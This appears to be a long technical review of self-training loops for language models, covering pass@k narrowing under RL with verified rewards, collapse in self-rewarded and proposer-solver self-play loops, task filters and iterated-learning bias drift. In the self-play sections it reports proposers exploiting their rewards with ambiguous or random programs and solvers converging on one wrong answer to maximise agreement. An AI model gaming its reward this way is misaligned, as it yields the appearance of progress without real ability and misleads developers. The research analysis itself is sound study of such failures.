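To see how the model handled unfamiliar problems, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with the alternating loop. It rose with DPO, but the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened. They conclude that DPO improved accuracy on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the gap can widen without any loss on hard problems. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stays at 10% on the hardest, their measure of the gap grows from 75% to 80%.

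### Fewer problems solved in many tries

Reinforcement learning with checked answers often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this finding widely known in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Lucky guesses by the base model probably don't explain the pattern, because when the researchers read its solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

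*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossover as polarisation, in which training makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. Suppose a model solves one problem on 50% of its tries and another on 1%. Across the two problems, its pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the two success rates to 90% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

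A model can lose a rare correct solution during training even if that solution is never penalised. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers will contain no correct one 92% of the time. All eight answers then get the same reward, so GRPO makes no update from that problem. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, and they can make the correct solution rarer before training has reinforced it.

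Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B for 1,000 GRPO updates and repeated the run with three seeds. The results on competition mathematics were:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| After training | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |

The drop in pass@256 is about as large as the variation between seeds, so on average the model had gained almost nothing at 256 tries but hadn't clearly got worse. But on problems that the original model solved on less than 10% of its tries but could usually solve within 256, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points, and the entropy of the answers fell to 19% of its original value. The exact size of this loss is doubtful, because Zhou counts 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 overall. Both counts can be right only if they come from different sets of problems.

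Much of the damage came after pass@1 had stopped rising. In one of Zhou's runs, pass@1 was 25.0% at both step 300 and step 1,000, but the loss on the rarely solved problems grew from 16 to 39 points between those steps.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues found a similar late loss in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, or 140 steps. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The training curve did not show this loss, because success on the training problems kept rising throughout.

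Their explanation starts from how much a small increase in a problem's success rate $p$ adds to pass@k:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

When the model's chance of solving a problem in one try rises slightly, pass@$k$ rises by that amount times $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the current chance. For $k=256$, this factor is about 198 if the model solves the problem once in a thousand tries, and practically zero if it solves it once in eight. For pass@1 it is 1 in both cases. Most updates come from problems with at least one correct answer among the eight samples. These updates can raise pass@1 but hardly help pass@256, and they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

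Two changes to training support this explanation. When Suqin Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where none of its eight answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. For problems that the original model had failed eight times, Zhou replaced training with a penalty for moving away from that model. Pass@1 then reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%, both higher than with ordinary GRPO, so higher accuracy doesn't require losing rare solutions.

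### Where the results disagree

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports gains at large $k$. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model as $k$ grew, but a 32-billion-parameter one stayed ahead at every $k$ tested. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rare in pretraining data, training extended the range of puzzles that models of both sizes could solve. Size alone doesn't determine whether a trained model stays ahead, since one of the 32-billion-parameter models that Yue and colleagues tested fell about 9% behind its base model at 128 tries on another set of maths problems.

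*Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This partly matches what Suqin Yuan and colleagues saw when they followed individual problems. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number of solvable problems later became unsolvable. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% probability of going unsolved in 256 tries.

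The disagreement may therefore depend partly on when researchers measure, since an early checkpoint mostly captures the gains and a late one also includes the losses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that further gains require something from outside the loop, because training can't reinforce a solution that the model never finds.

Sampling settings matter too. Yue's group, Zhou and Suqin Yuan's group all used a temperature of 0.6, which further narrows the output of an already confident model. A higher temperature might recover some of the lost solutions. Zhou's theory predicts that it can't recover solutions whose probability is already close to zero, but he lists this as still to be tested.

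### A rewarded score that collapses

In these experiments, the rewarded score at least kept its gains, but *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a loop in which it lost them. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve programming problems in Python. A program ran every solution and rewarded it only if it passed all the tests. The model's own judgement therefore can't have caused the loss, whereas it could have caused the collapses under majority voting.

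Lin first trained the 7-billion-parameter model once for 200 steps to see how the score changed. It rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The type of problem and the reward stayed the same, so a change of task can't explain the fall. Lin attributes it to over-optimisation, in which training first strengthens useful habits from pretraining, then narrows the model to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. Lin inferred this from the score curve rather than from a measurement of diversity.

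The curve is also noisy because each step's score comes from a single randomly chosen problem. The score is the share of the model's 16 answers that pass the tests, and Lin averages over five steps to show trends. The noise matters in a follow-up experiment, where he restarted training from saved checkpoints for 20 steps. The run from step 50 ended at 81% and the run from step 150 ended at 0%, but their averages over all 20 steps were 27% and 24%, so the checkpoint from step 150 could still write working code.

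The main experiment splits training into ten campaigns of up to 20 steps, each starting from weights that the previous campaign produced. The basic version uses REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which here multiplies each update by the raw reward. Lin compared three changes:

- GRPO subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers to a problem.
- Early stopping carries forward the checkpoint with the highest score. It also limits the next campaign to three steps more than the previous one took to reach its peak, with a minimum of eight.
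- CARE, a controller that acts between campaigns, compares the last score with the peak and decides which checkpoint to use and how long to train next.

The table gives the final scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Final score | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
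| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with CARE | 20.4% | 10.9–28.6% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

GRPO and early stopping each nearly doubled plain REINFORCE's score, although the intervals overlap. Combining them didn't reliably help. Two of the three seeds did better than with GRPO alone, but the third reached 64.8% in campaign seven and fell to zero by the end of campaign ten.

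Results were lower at 3 billion parameters. REINFORCE ended at 4.9%, GRPO at 6.8%, early stopping at 8.2% and CARE at 9.5%. CARE scored an average of 4.6 points higher than REINFORCE, with an interval from 0.4 to 8.9.

Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% in a related test, higher than every final score in the table. The interventions seem to have preserved more of the original ability without adding to it. Early stopping means fewer training steps, so it may have helped simply by changing the model less.

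The measured loss of ability depends on the test. After five campaigns of REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.3% on one set of Python problems, far below the 37.7% scored by a 32-billion-parameter model that had not gone through the loop. On another set, the smaller model scored higher, with 41.5% against 34.2%.

### What carries over between campaigns

Lin found that GRPO's advantage came from what one campaign passed on to the next. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average score at the end of each campaign.

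| Campaign | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 19% | 15% | 11% | 22% | 22% | 23% | 15% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| GRPO | 19% | 13% | 17% | 18% | 28% | 26% | 21% | 24% | 17% | 21% |

GRPO was ahead in every campaign from the fifth on. Neither row shows a steady trend, and an experiment that stopped after four campaigns would have shown almost no difference.

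GRPO may carry over better because its updates are less random. It subtracts the average reward, which removes much of the randomness without changing the expected direction of the update. If all 16 solutions to a problem pass, for example, GRPO makes no update, while REINFORCE still reinforces every one of them. Random changes to the weights persist into the next campaign, so reducing them should give later campaigns a better starting point. Lin measured the better carryover but didn't test this explanation.

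Within a campaign, REINFORCE and GRPO train the model towards the same reward at the same learning rate. The score fell from an average peak of 34.3% to an average final score of 16.6% with REINFORCE, and from 36.9% to 20.4% with GRPO, a fall of about 17 points in both cases. On average, 78% of the fall under REINFORCE happened in a single step, which Lin calls a cliff.

But noise alone could produce a gap of this size. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean. If a model's ability never changed and each score had a random error of nine points, the peak would be about 17 points above the last score. Errors of nine points or more are likely because each score is based on so few problems. A single hard problem could also cause a sudden drop. The gap is weak evidence of a real decline within each campaign, and it may be similar in size under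 both rules because it was measured in a similar way. Testing every saved checkpoint on the same few hundred problems would show how much of the fall is real.

### The optimiser, model size and self-reward

Other experiments suggest that much of the collapse Lin reported comes from the training set-up. Like Lin, Suqin Yuan and colleagues used REINFORCE on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the same peak learning rate and no KL penalty. After 140 steps, the model's pass@1 on MATH-500 had risen from 64.5% to 75.5%. They used 1,024 problems per step, whereas Lin appears to have used one. They also gave wrong answers a negative reward, and their task was mathematics instead of programming. Any of these differences could explain the better result, but batch size is an obvious candidate, because single-problem updates led to collapse within 20 steps in the majority-voting experiments by He's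 group.

Large models can collapse under correct rewards too. *Ring-Zero* used one program to generate answers and another to calculate updates. Because of rounding differences, the two programs gave the same token slightly different probabilities, and training amplified the mismatch. With the usual calculation, the 104-billion-parameter model's entropy and reward crashed within about 800 steps. Limiting the effect of extreme mismatches delayed the crash to about step 2,700, so a 2,000-step test would have missed it. A corrected calculation kept training stable, and with a small KL penalty added, the trillion-parameter model improved over 3,600 steps.

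The KL penalty had opposite effects in the two studies. In *Ring-Zero*, removing it caused a crash. In Lin's early tests, which chained three 50-step campaigns, runs with a penalty ended near zero, while the run without one ended at 22%. Lin suggests that the penalty held the model close to the damaged weights from the previous campaign. That can't explain why the first campaign, which started from undamaged weights, also ended near zero. These tests are weak evidence against KL penalties because each setting was run only once and the scores were so noisy.

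Lin's results at 3 billion parameters suggest that small size may make a model more fragile, but he compared only two sizes of one model family. A third model, Gemma-3-4B, rose from 0% to 32.8% and fell back to 0% in a single 20-step run.

None of this shows how much self-reward would add to the collapse, because Lin never trained a model on its own judgement. Separating the causes would require runs that differ only in the source of the reward, with the same model, problems, batch size, update rule and number of steps. One run would use the test results and another the model's own verdicts. A third would shuffle the test results among the 16 answers to each problem, which keeps the number of rewards the same but removes the information in them.

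If the run with shuffled rewards collapses as quickly as the run with real test results, the updates themselves are causing the collapse. If the run with real results stays stable and the self-judged run collapses, the cause is the self-judged reward. Shafayat's group made the second comparison for mathematics, and the run rewarded with true answers kept improving while the run rewarded by majority vote failed. For Lin's programming task, separating the effects of the optimiser and of model size would require repeating the same runs with both REINFORCE and GRPO, and with a much larger model.

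## Loops in which the model also writes its own tasks

In a majority-voting loop, the problems are the only input that the loop can't change. But a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model masters it, so some developers have the model write new ones. In this proposer-solver loop, a form of self-play, the proposer writes problems and the solver tries to solve them. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does, and the solver can earn rewards only on the proposer's problems. The two roles can belong to separate models or to one model with two prompts. Unless something outside the loop checks the problems or the answers, training no longer depends on anything the loop can't change.

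### How the proposer's reward sets the difficulty

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one base model and had them write and solve mathematics problems. To score a problem, they sampled ten answers from the solver and measured the share $\hat p$ that agreed with the most common one. The proposer's reward is

$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{|C|}{B}\right),$$

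where $|C|$ is the number of similarly worded problems in a batch of $B$. Leaving out this repetition penalty, a problem on which five of ten answers agree earns 1. If training raises the agreement to eight of ten, the same problem earns only 0.4, so the proposer has to write something harder.

The target of one half comes from the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails. The solver can learn more from an update when this variance is higher. But $\hat p$ measures only agreement, so the proposer gets the same reward even when the five matching answers are wrong.

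Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a reward based on correct answers. The solver tries each task eight times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposer earns nothing, and otherwise it earns 1 minus the success rate. For a task that the solver solves with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8,$$

which is highest at $p\approx0.26$. Zhao's group describes the target as moderate difficulty, but the formula favours tasks that the solver fails about three quarters of the time.

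### R-Zero round by round

Each R-Zero round begins by training the proposer for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The proposer then writes 8,000 problems, and the researchers keep those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, so four rounds contain only 60 solver steps. It earns a reward whenever its answer matches the majority answer.

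The table shows the average score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven mathematics tests. It also shows label accuracy, the share of majority answers that Google's Gemini model judged correct. In a second version of the loop, one model played both roles.

| Rounds | Two models, score | Two models, label accuracy | One model, score | One model, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6% | – | 42.6% | – |
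| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

With two models, most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round lowered the score by more than the second and third had raised it. With one model, the score began to fall in the second round. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the two-model version also gained most in the first round, when its score rose from 48.6% to 52.4%. It then rose to 53.2% and 53.6%.

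The labels became less reliable from the second round on, two rounds before the two-model score fell. When OpenAI's GPT-4o checked 200 problems per round, it rated 79%, 69% and 63% of the labels correct in the first three rounds. The two checkers differed by 14 points in round three, which is too much to be sampling error, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but it declined steeply by both measures.

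The problems also became harder, though less clearly. The solver from round one got 59% of the first round's problems right, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. The untrained base model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44%, which is not a steady fall. Difficulty may therefore not explain all of the decline in label accuracy. Training also makes the solver more consistent, so the problems on which its answers still disagree may increasingly be those where its most common answer does not indicate the correct one.

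Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main reason the scores fall. They also ran the loop on smaller models and found that larger ones began to decline later. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three rounds, when 49% were correct.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because each model first got worse after training on the next round's labels, which were 53% correct for the small model and 42% for the larger one. Still, the larger model improved with labels that were only 49% correct, so no single accuracy threshold fits both. The researchers suggest a loss of diversity or a build-up of the model's own biases as other possible causes.

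Some damage may have begun before the scores fell. After each round, the researchers trained a copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on problems with known answers. The copy from the first round scored 50.6%, the second 51.3% and the third 49.6%. The third round slightly raised the model's own score but made it a worse starting point for further training. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no such drop.

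### When a program supplies the answers

Zhao and colleagues avoided voted labels by using tasks about short Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Before a task enters training, the system runs the code in Python and rejects it if it fails, uses forbidden modules or gives different outputs in two runs. The recorded results serve as the answer key, which is as reliable for a hard program as for an easy one.

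One model played both roles, starting from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Training lasted 500 steps, each with new tasks, so it had 500 rounds. The table shows average scores on programming and mathematics tests for the coding versions of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2% | 50.4% | 10.2 |
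| 14 billion | 40.1% | 53.3% | 13.2 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had trained only on code. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics and from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

R-Zero's one-model version declined after a single round, whereas Absolute Zero, which also uses one model, ran for hundreds of rounds. Separate weights are therefore not essential when the answers are reliable, although the two systems also differ in their tasks and the size of a round. Over a short run, Absolute Zero's outside checker gave no visible advantage. When Huang's group compared the two on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, Absolute Zero reached 46.4% in mathematics and R-Zero 49.9% (a slightly higher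 third-round figure than in the table above), though R-Zero had the advantage of training directly on mathematics.

In two of three comparisons, most of the gain came without training the proposer. With the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the full Absolute Zero loop raised the average score from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao's group trained only the solver and prompted the model for new tasks, the average reached 45.4%, or 80% of the full gain. In R-Zero, a solver trained on problems from an untrained proposer got about a third of the full gain with 4 billion parameters and two thirds with 8 billion.

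### Filtering the tasks or correcting the reward

Absolute Zero has both a filter that keeps out faulty tasks and a reward based on true answers, so its success doesn't show which of the two keeps training stable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 for up to 700 steps to predict the output of programs it wrote itself. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, every readable proposal entered training.

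The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's true output or according to the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer received a larger reward when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had stated. A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language of 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result.

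| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Its own answer | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Its own answer | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
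| Off | Agreement | Its own answer | 0.7% | 18% |

With the agreement reward and no filter, the Python solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its agreement was close to 100% and its accuracy close to zero. With true outputs as the reward, training failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, so even a correct comparison with the recorded output taught the solver nothing useful.

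Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable, and that no reward can do so without one. The second claim holds for Python but not for the artificial language, where a solver rewarded using true outputs stayed near its starting level without a filter. The language itself ruled out ambiguous results, which left little to filter out.

The first claim conflicts with the experiments on fixed problems. Competition problems have definite answers and would pass such a filter, yet training on them with majority voting eventually collapsed. Pu's runs may have been too short to show a collapse. At eight problems per step, 700 steps use 5,600 problems, fewer than the competition-problem run by Shafayat and colleagues had used when its accuracy peaked. Pu's agreement reward was also gentler than an all-or-nothing vote. The results suggest that filtering protects strongly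 against collapse for several hundred steps, but they do not guarantee that it will in longer runs.

Surprisingly, in Python without a filter, the agreement-rewarded solver collapsed faster when the proposer used true outputs than when it used its own answers. Pu attributes this to the proposer writing cleaner tasks when it uses true outputs, which makes the solver's answers converge sooner. But in the artificial language, the run with true outputs ended higher, at 38% compared with 18%, so the pattern may not be general.

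### How much leakage a filter can tolerate

Pu's group also let through a fixed share of the programs that the filter should have rejected, using agreement as the solver's reward. When 5% got through, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 16 to 44 points, but accuracy on the Python test fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Python accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average over several tests stayed slightly above its starting level, so someone who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

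Loosening the filter partway through training did harm only after a long delay. The researchers trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. For the next 250 steps, the run matched one that kept the strict filter throughout. By step 450, it had fallen to 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the run that had the same leak from the start and ended at almost full accuracy. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the discrepancy.

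### SeRL's difficulty filter

A valid problem can still be unsuitable for majority voting. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 500 human-written mathematics problems and had the model write similar ones, without separately rewarding it for writing them. Their filter removed problems that were too similar to earlier ones, too long or too short, or about images the model couldn't see. It also kept only problems on which the most common answer received between 20% and 80% of the 16 votes.

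Without these limits on agreement, the reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps, early in the first round of roughly 470 batches. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model often reasoned correctly and then gave zero as its final answer, whatever the problem. Its accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 11.6%, compared with 52.6% for the filtered loop after the same number of steps.

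Fang's group blames problems that were too hard to produce a stable vote, which the lower limit removes. The upper limit probably matters too. The group's update rule compares each reward with the average for the whole batch, so unanimous answers can still gain probability. Once the model answers zero to everything, every vote is unanimous, and the upper limit excludes all those problems from training. The group removed both limits together, so its test doesn't separate their effects.

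With the full filter, accuracy on MATH-500 changed as follows:

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% | 52.6% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 52.0% |

SeRL's six rounds contain about 2,800 batches, each with newly written problems and new votes, so the run is much longer than R-Zero's or Absolute Zero's. Performance plateaued after round three but did not collapse. Fang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the model's underlying ability, because the accuracy of its majority answer over 16 tries did not keep improving either. Training with true answers reached 49.7% but ran for only one round, so SeRL's higher final score doesn't show that its rewards were better.

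### Problems that earn rewards but teach nothing

Normally, the proposer's reward for one kind of problem falls as the solver learns to solve it, so the proposer has to switch to another kind to keep earning high rewards. The reward doesn't fall if the solver can't improve. Suppose a program prints one of ten values at random. The solver will be right 10% of the time however long it trains, so a proposer whose reward is the failure rate keeps earning 0.9. In Pu's unfiltered runs, the proposer exploited the reward in much this way by writing ambiguous programs.

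Running a program twice catches most of these random programs, but one in ten passes by chance. Absolute Zero also forbids modules that provide random numbers or the time. Its proposer gets no reward when all eight attempts fail, but under that rule alone the random program would still receive an average reward of 0.47.

Under majority voting, an ambiguous problem stops earning a reward, but by then the solver has learned an arbitrary answer to it. R-Zero's filter removes some of these problems. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three general reasoning tests rose only from 26.3% before training to 26.7% after three rounds, compared with 31.2% with the filter.

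A program can also be valid and solvable but irrelevant to anything worth learning. According to Pu and colleagues, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that proposers exploited their rewards, and it added a third role that scores problems for relevance.

### A shrinking supply of useful tasks

A proposer can also follow the rules and still run short of useful tasks. In Pu's run with a strict filter and true outputs as the reward, the solver learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while new tasks kept arriving. It then improved more slowly by repeating stored tasks until about step 440, when it stopped improving.

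Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool in the filtered run with the agreement reward, or about one new task from the 128 proposals at each step. Most of the others were outside the range of difficulty useful to the solver, rather than faulty. Letting in faulty programs didn't help, because the share of usable proposals rose only in runs where the solver had already collapsed.

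A lack of variety makes the shortage worse. In R-Zero, removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score after three rounds from 49.1% to 45.8%. But the penalty compares only the wording of problems within one batch, so it can't stop the proposer from returning to the same ideas in every round. Absolute Zero shows the proposer six earlier tasks and asks for a different one. Replacing these examples with a fixed prompt lowered the average score from 46.8% to 43.8%, about twice the loss from leaving the proposer untrained.

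Pu's group recommends occasionally adding outside tasks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) similarly gives R-Zero's proposer human-written examples and chooses medium-difficulty problems from both human and generated sets. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), an external search environment provides material for increasingly complex questions.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the proposer. A frozen model revises existing tasks, and the current solver's results determine which revisions to keep. The ablations in Absolute Zero suggest that this need not reduce performance much. An untrained proposer also can't learn to exploit a reward, though selection could still favour tasks that the solver fails for the wrong reasons.

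## How biases, preferences and safety behaviour shift over rounds

Most of the loops described so far reward correct answers, agreement among answers or a judge's approval. These rewards rarely measure a model's opinions, writing style or tendency to refuse harmful requests. Those traits can change anyway, because each update alters weights that also affect behaviour outside the training task.

### Iterated learning

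Researchers who study the evolution of language have long worked with similar chains, which they call iterated learning. One learner hears examples, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them and produces new examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that a chain of ideal learners eventually reflects the learners' own biases, whichever language it started with.

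The prior $P(h)$ expresses these biases. It is the probability that a learner gives to language $h$ before hearing anything, so a learner needs little evidence to adopt a language with a high prior. After hearing examples $d$, the learner calculates $P(h\mid d)=P(d\mid h)P(h)/P(d)$ and picks a language at random with these probabilities. Suppose one generation speaks each language with its prior probability. The examples $d$ then occur with overall probability $P(d)$, and the next generation speaks language $h$ with probability

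$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h).$$

Once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there. Griffiths and Kalish showed that it also gets there from any starting point, under these conditions:

- All learners have the same prior, and they know how speakers produce examples.
- Each learner picks a language at random from $P(h\mid d)$ instead of choosing the most probable one.
- Each learner hears only the previous learner's examples.
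- Any language can eventually give way to any other, so the chain can't get stuck.

The amount of data affects only how fast the shift happens. Suppose learners estimate how often people use one of two words, and their prior is centred on 60% and carries as much weight as ten examples. If the first speakers use the word 90% of the time, its expected share changes as follows.

| Generations | 100 examples each | 1,000 examples each |
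|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 89% |
| 10 | 72% | 87% |
| 50 | 60% | 78% |

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language. In an example that Griffiths and Kalish worked out, two languages agree on a share $s$ of objects, speakers make mistakes with probability $\varepsilon$, and each learner hears one example. In the long run, the language with the higher prior has the share

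$$\frac{s+(1-s)\varepsilon}{s+2(1-s)\varepsilon}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is 95%. The prior doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%. A slight preference of 60% stays at 60% among learners who pick at random but grows to 95% among learners who maximise. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can count as a form of maximising, so language models may well amplify their biases.

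*Iterated Learning* (Kalish et al., 2007) tested the theory on chains of people, each of whom learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The chains converged on the participants' biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that these chains settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever the starting relationship.

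For a language model, the weights at the start of each generation act as the prior. The theory fits best if the developer restarts from the same base model every time and trains only on the newest text. If training continues from the last weights, the prior changes. Real data or a judge can also lead the chain to a different result.

### Drift and selection in generated text

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, uses word-prediction models simple enough to solve exactly to separate two forces. Drift is the sampling error described earlier, here applied to any feature of the text. Suppose a feature has a share $\mu$ of the corpus, and each generation replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus with $M$ newly sampled tokens. The expected share stays at $\mu$, but it varies around that value with variance

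$$\frac{\alpha^2\mu(1-\mu)}{M}.$$

If a feature starts at 30%, each generation replaces the whole corpus and $M$ is 1,000, the typical deviation in either direction is 1.4 percentage points after one generation, 4.6 after ten and 14 after 100.

Selection comes from the rules that decide which text people or programs publish. Riis compared two such rules over 40 generations, using a five-symbol alphabet and a model that sees only a few symbols at a time. All structure longer than the model's context disappeared when the rule only reproduced the existing statistics, but some survived when the rule rewarded such structure. The paper gives two different figures for how much survived (0.109 and 2.57 bits). Riis expects that in open-ended prose, which has no equivalent of a proof checker, selection may reinforce existing social and editorial preferences.

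Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each of ten generations restarted from the base model and trained on 50,000 passages from its predecessor. They ran every chain with five seeds. One version kept all passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest on tests of whether a reader could recover the content.

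The group measured how regular the verb forms were and how "systematic" the sentences were, meaning how closely similar meanings went with similar grammar. The table gives the results for Llama 2 in English.

| Generation | Verb regularity, no filter | Systematicity, no filter | Systematicity, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
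| 5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The unfiltered loop did not reward regular verbs, but regularity rose throughout. By generation three, the model wrote "wringed" for "wrung", though "went" mostly survived to the end. German and Turkish also became more regular. Systematicity first rose and then fell well below its starting level, so stopping after three generations would have given the wrong direction for the long-run change. The random filter made almost no difference, ending at 0.33. The quality filter preserved systematicity and slowed the loss of irregular verbs.

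When Guo and colleagues started with artificial, perfectly regular text, systematicity fell from 0.52 to 0.33, close to the 0.31 reached from natural text. A shared prior would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove there is one, because both chains may still have been falling. Guo and colleagues describe iterated learning as a structural parallel to fine-tuning, not an exact model of it. They measured grammar, and opinions may behave differently.

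### Gender bias and political lean

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured social bias. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it generated itself. Each round started from the previous round's weights and discarded the older synthetic text. In one version, the model continued real biographies from their first 30 tokens, and in another it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

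To measure bias, the group had the model choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap in the table is the average squared difference between how often the model recognised men and women in each profession. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Rounds on own text | Completions, gap | Completions, MMLU | Whole texts, gap | Whole texts, MMLU |
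|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

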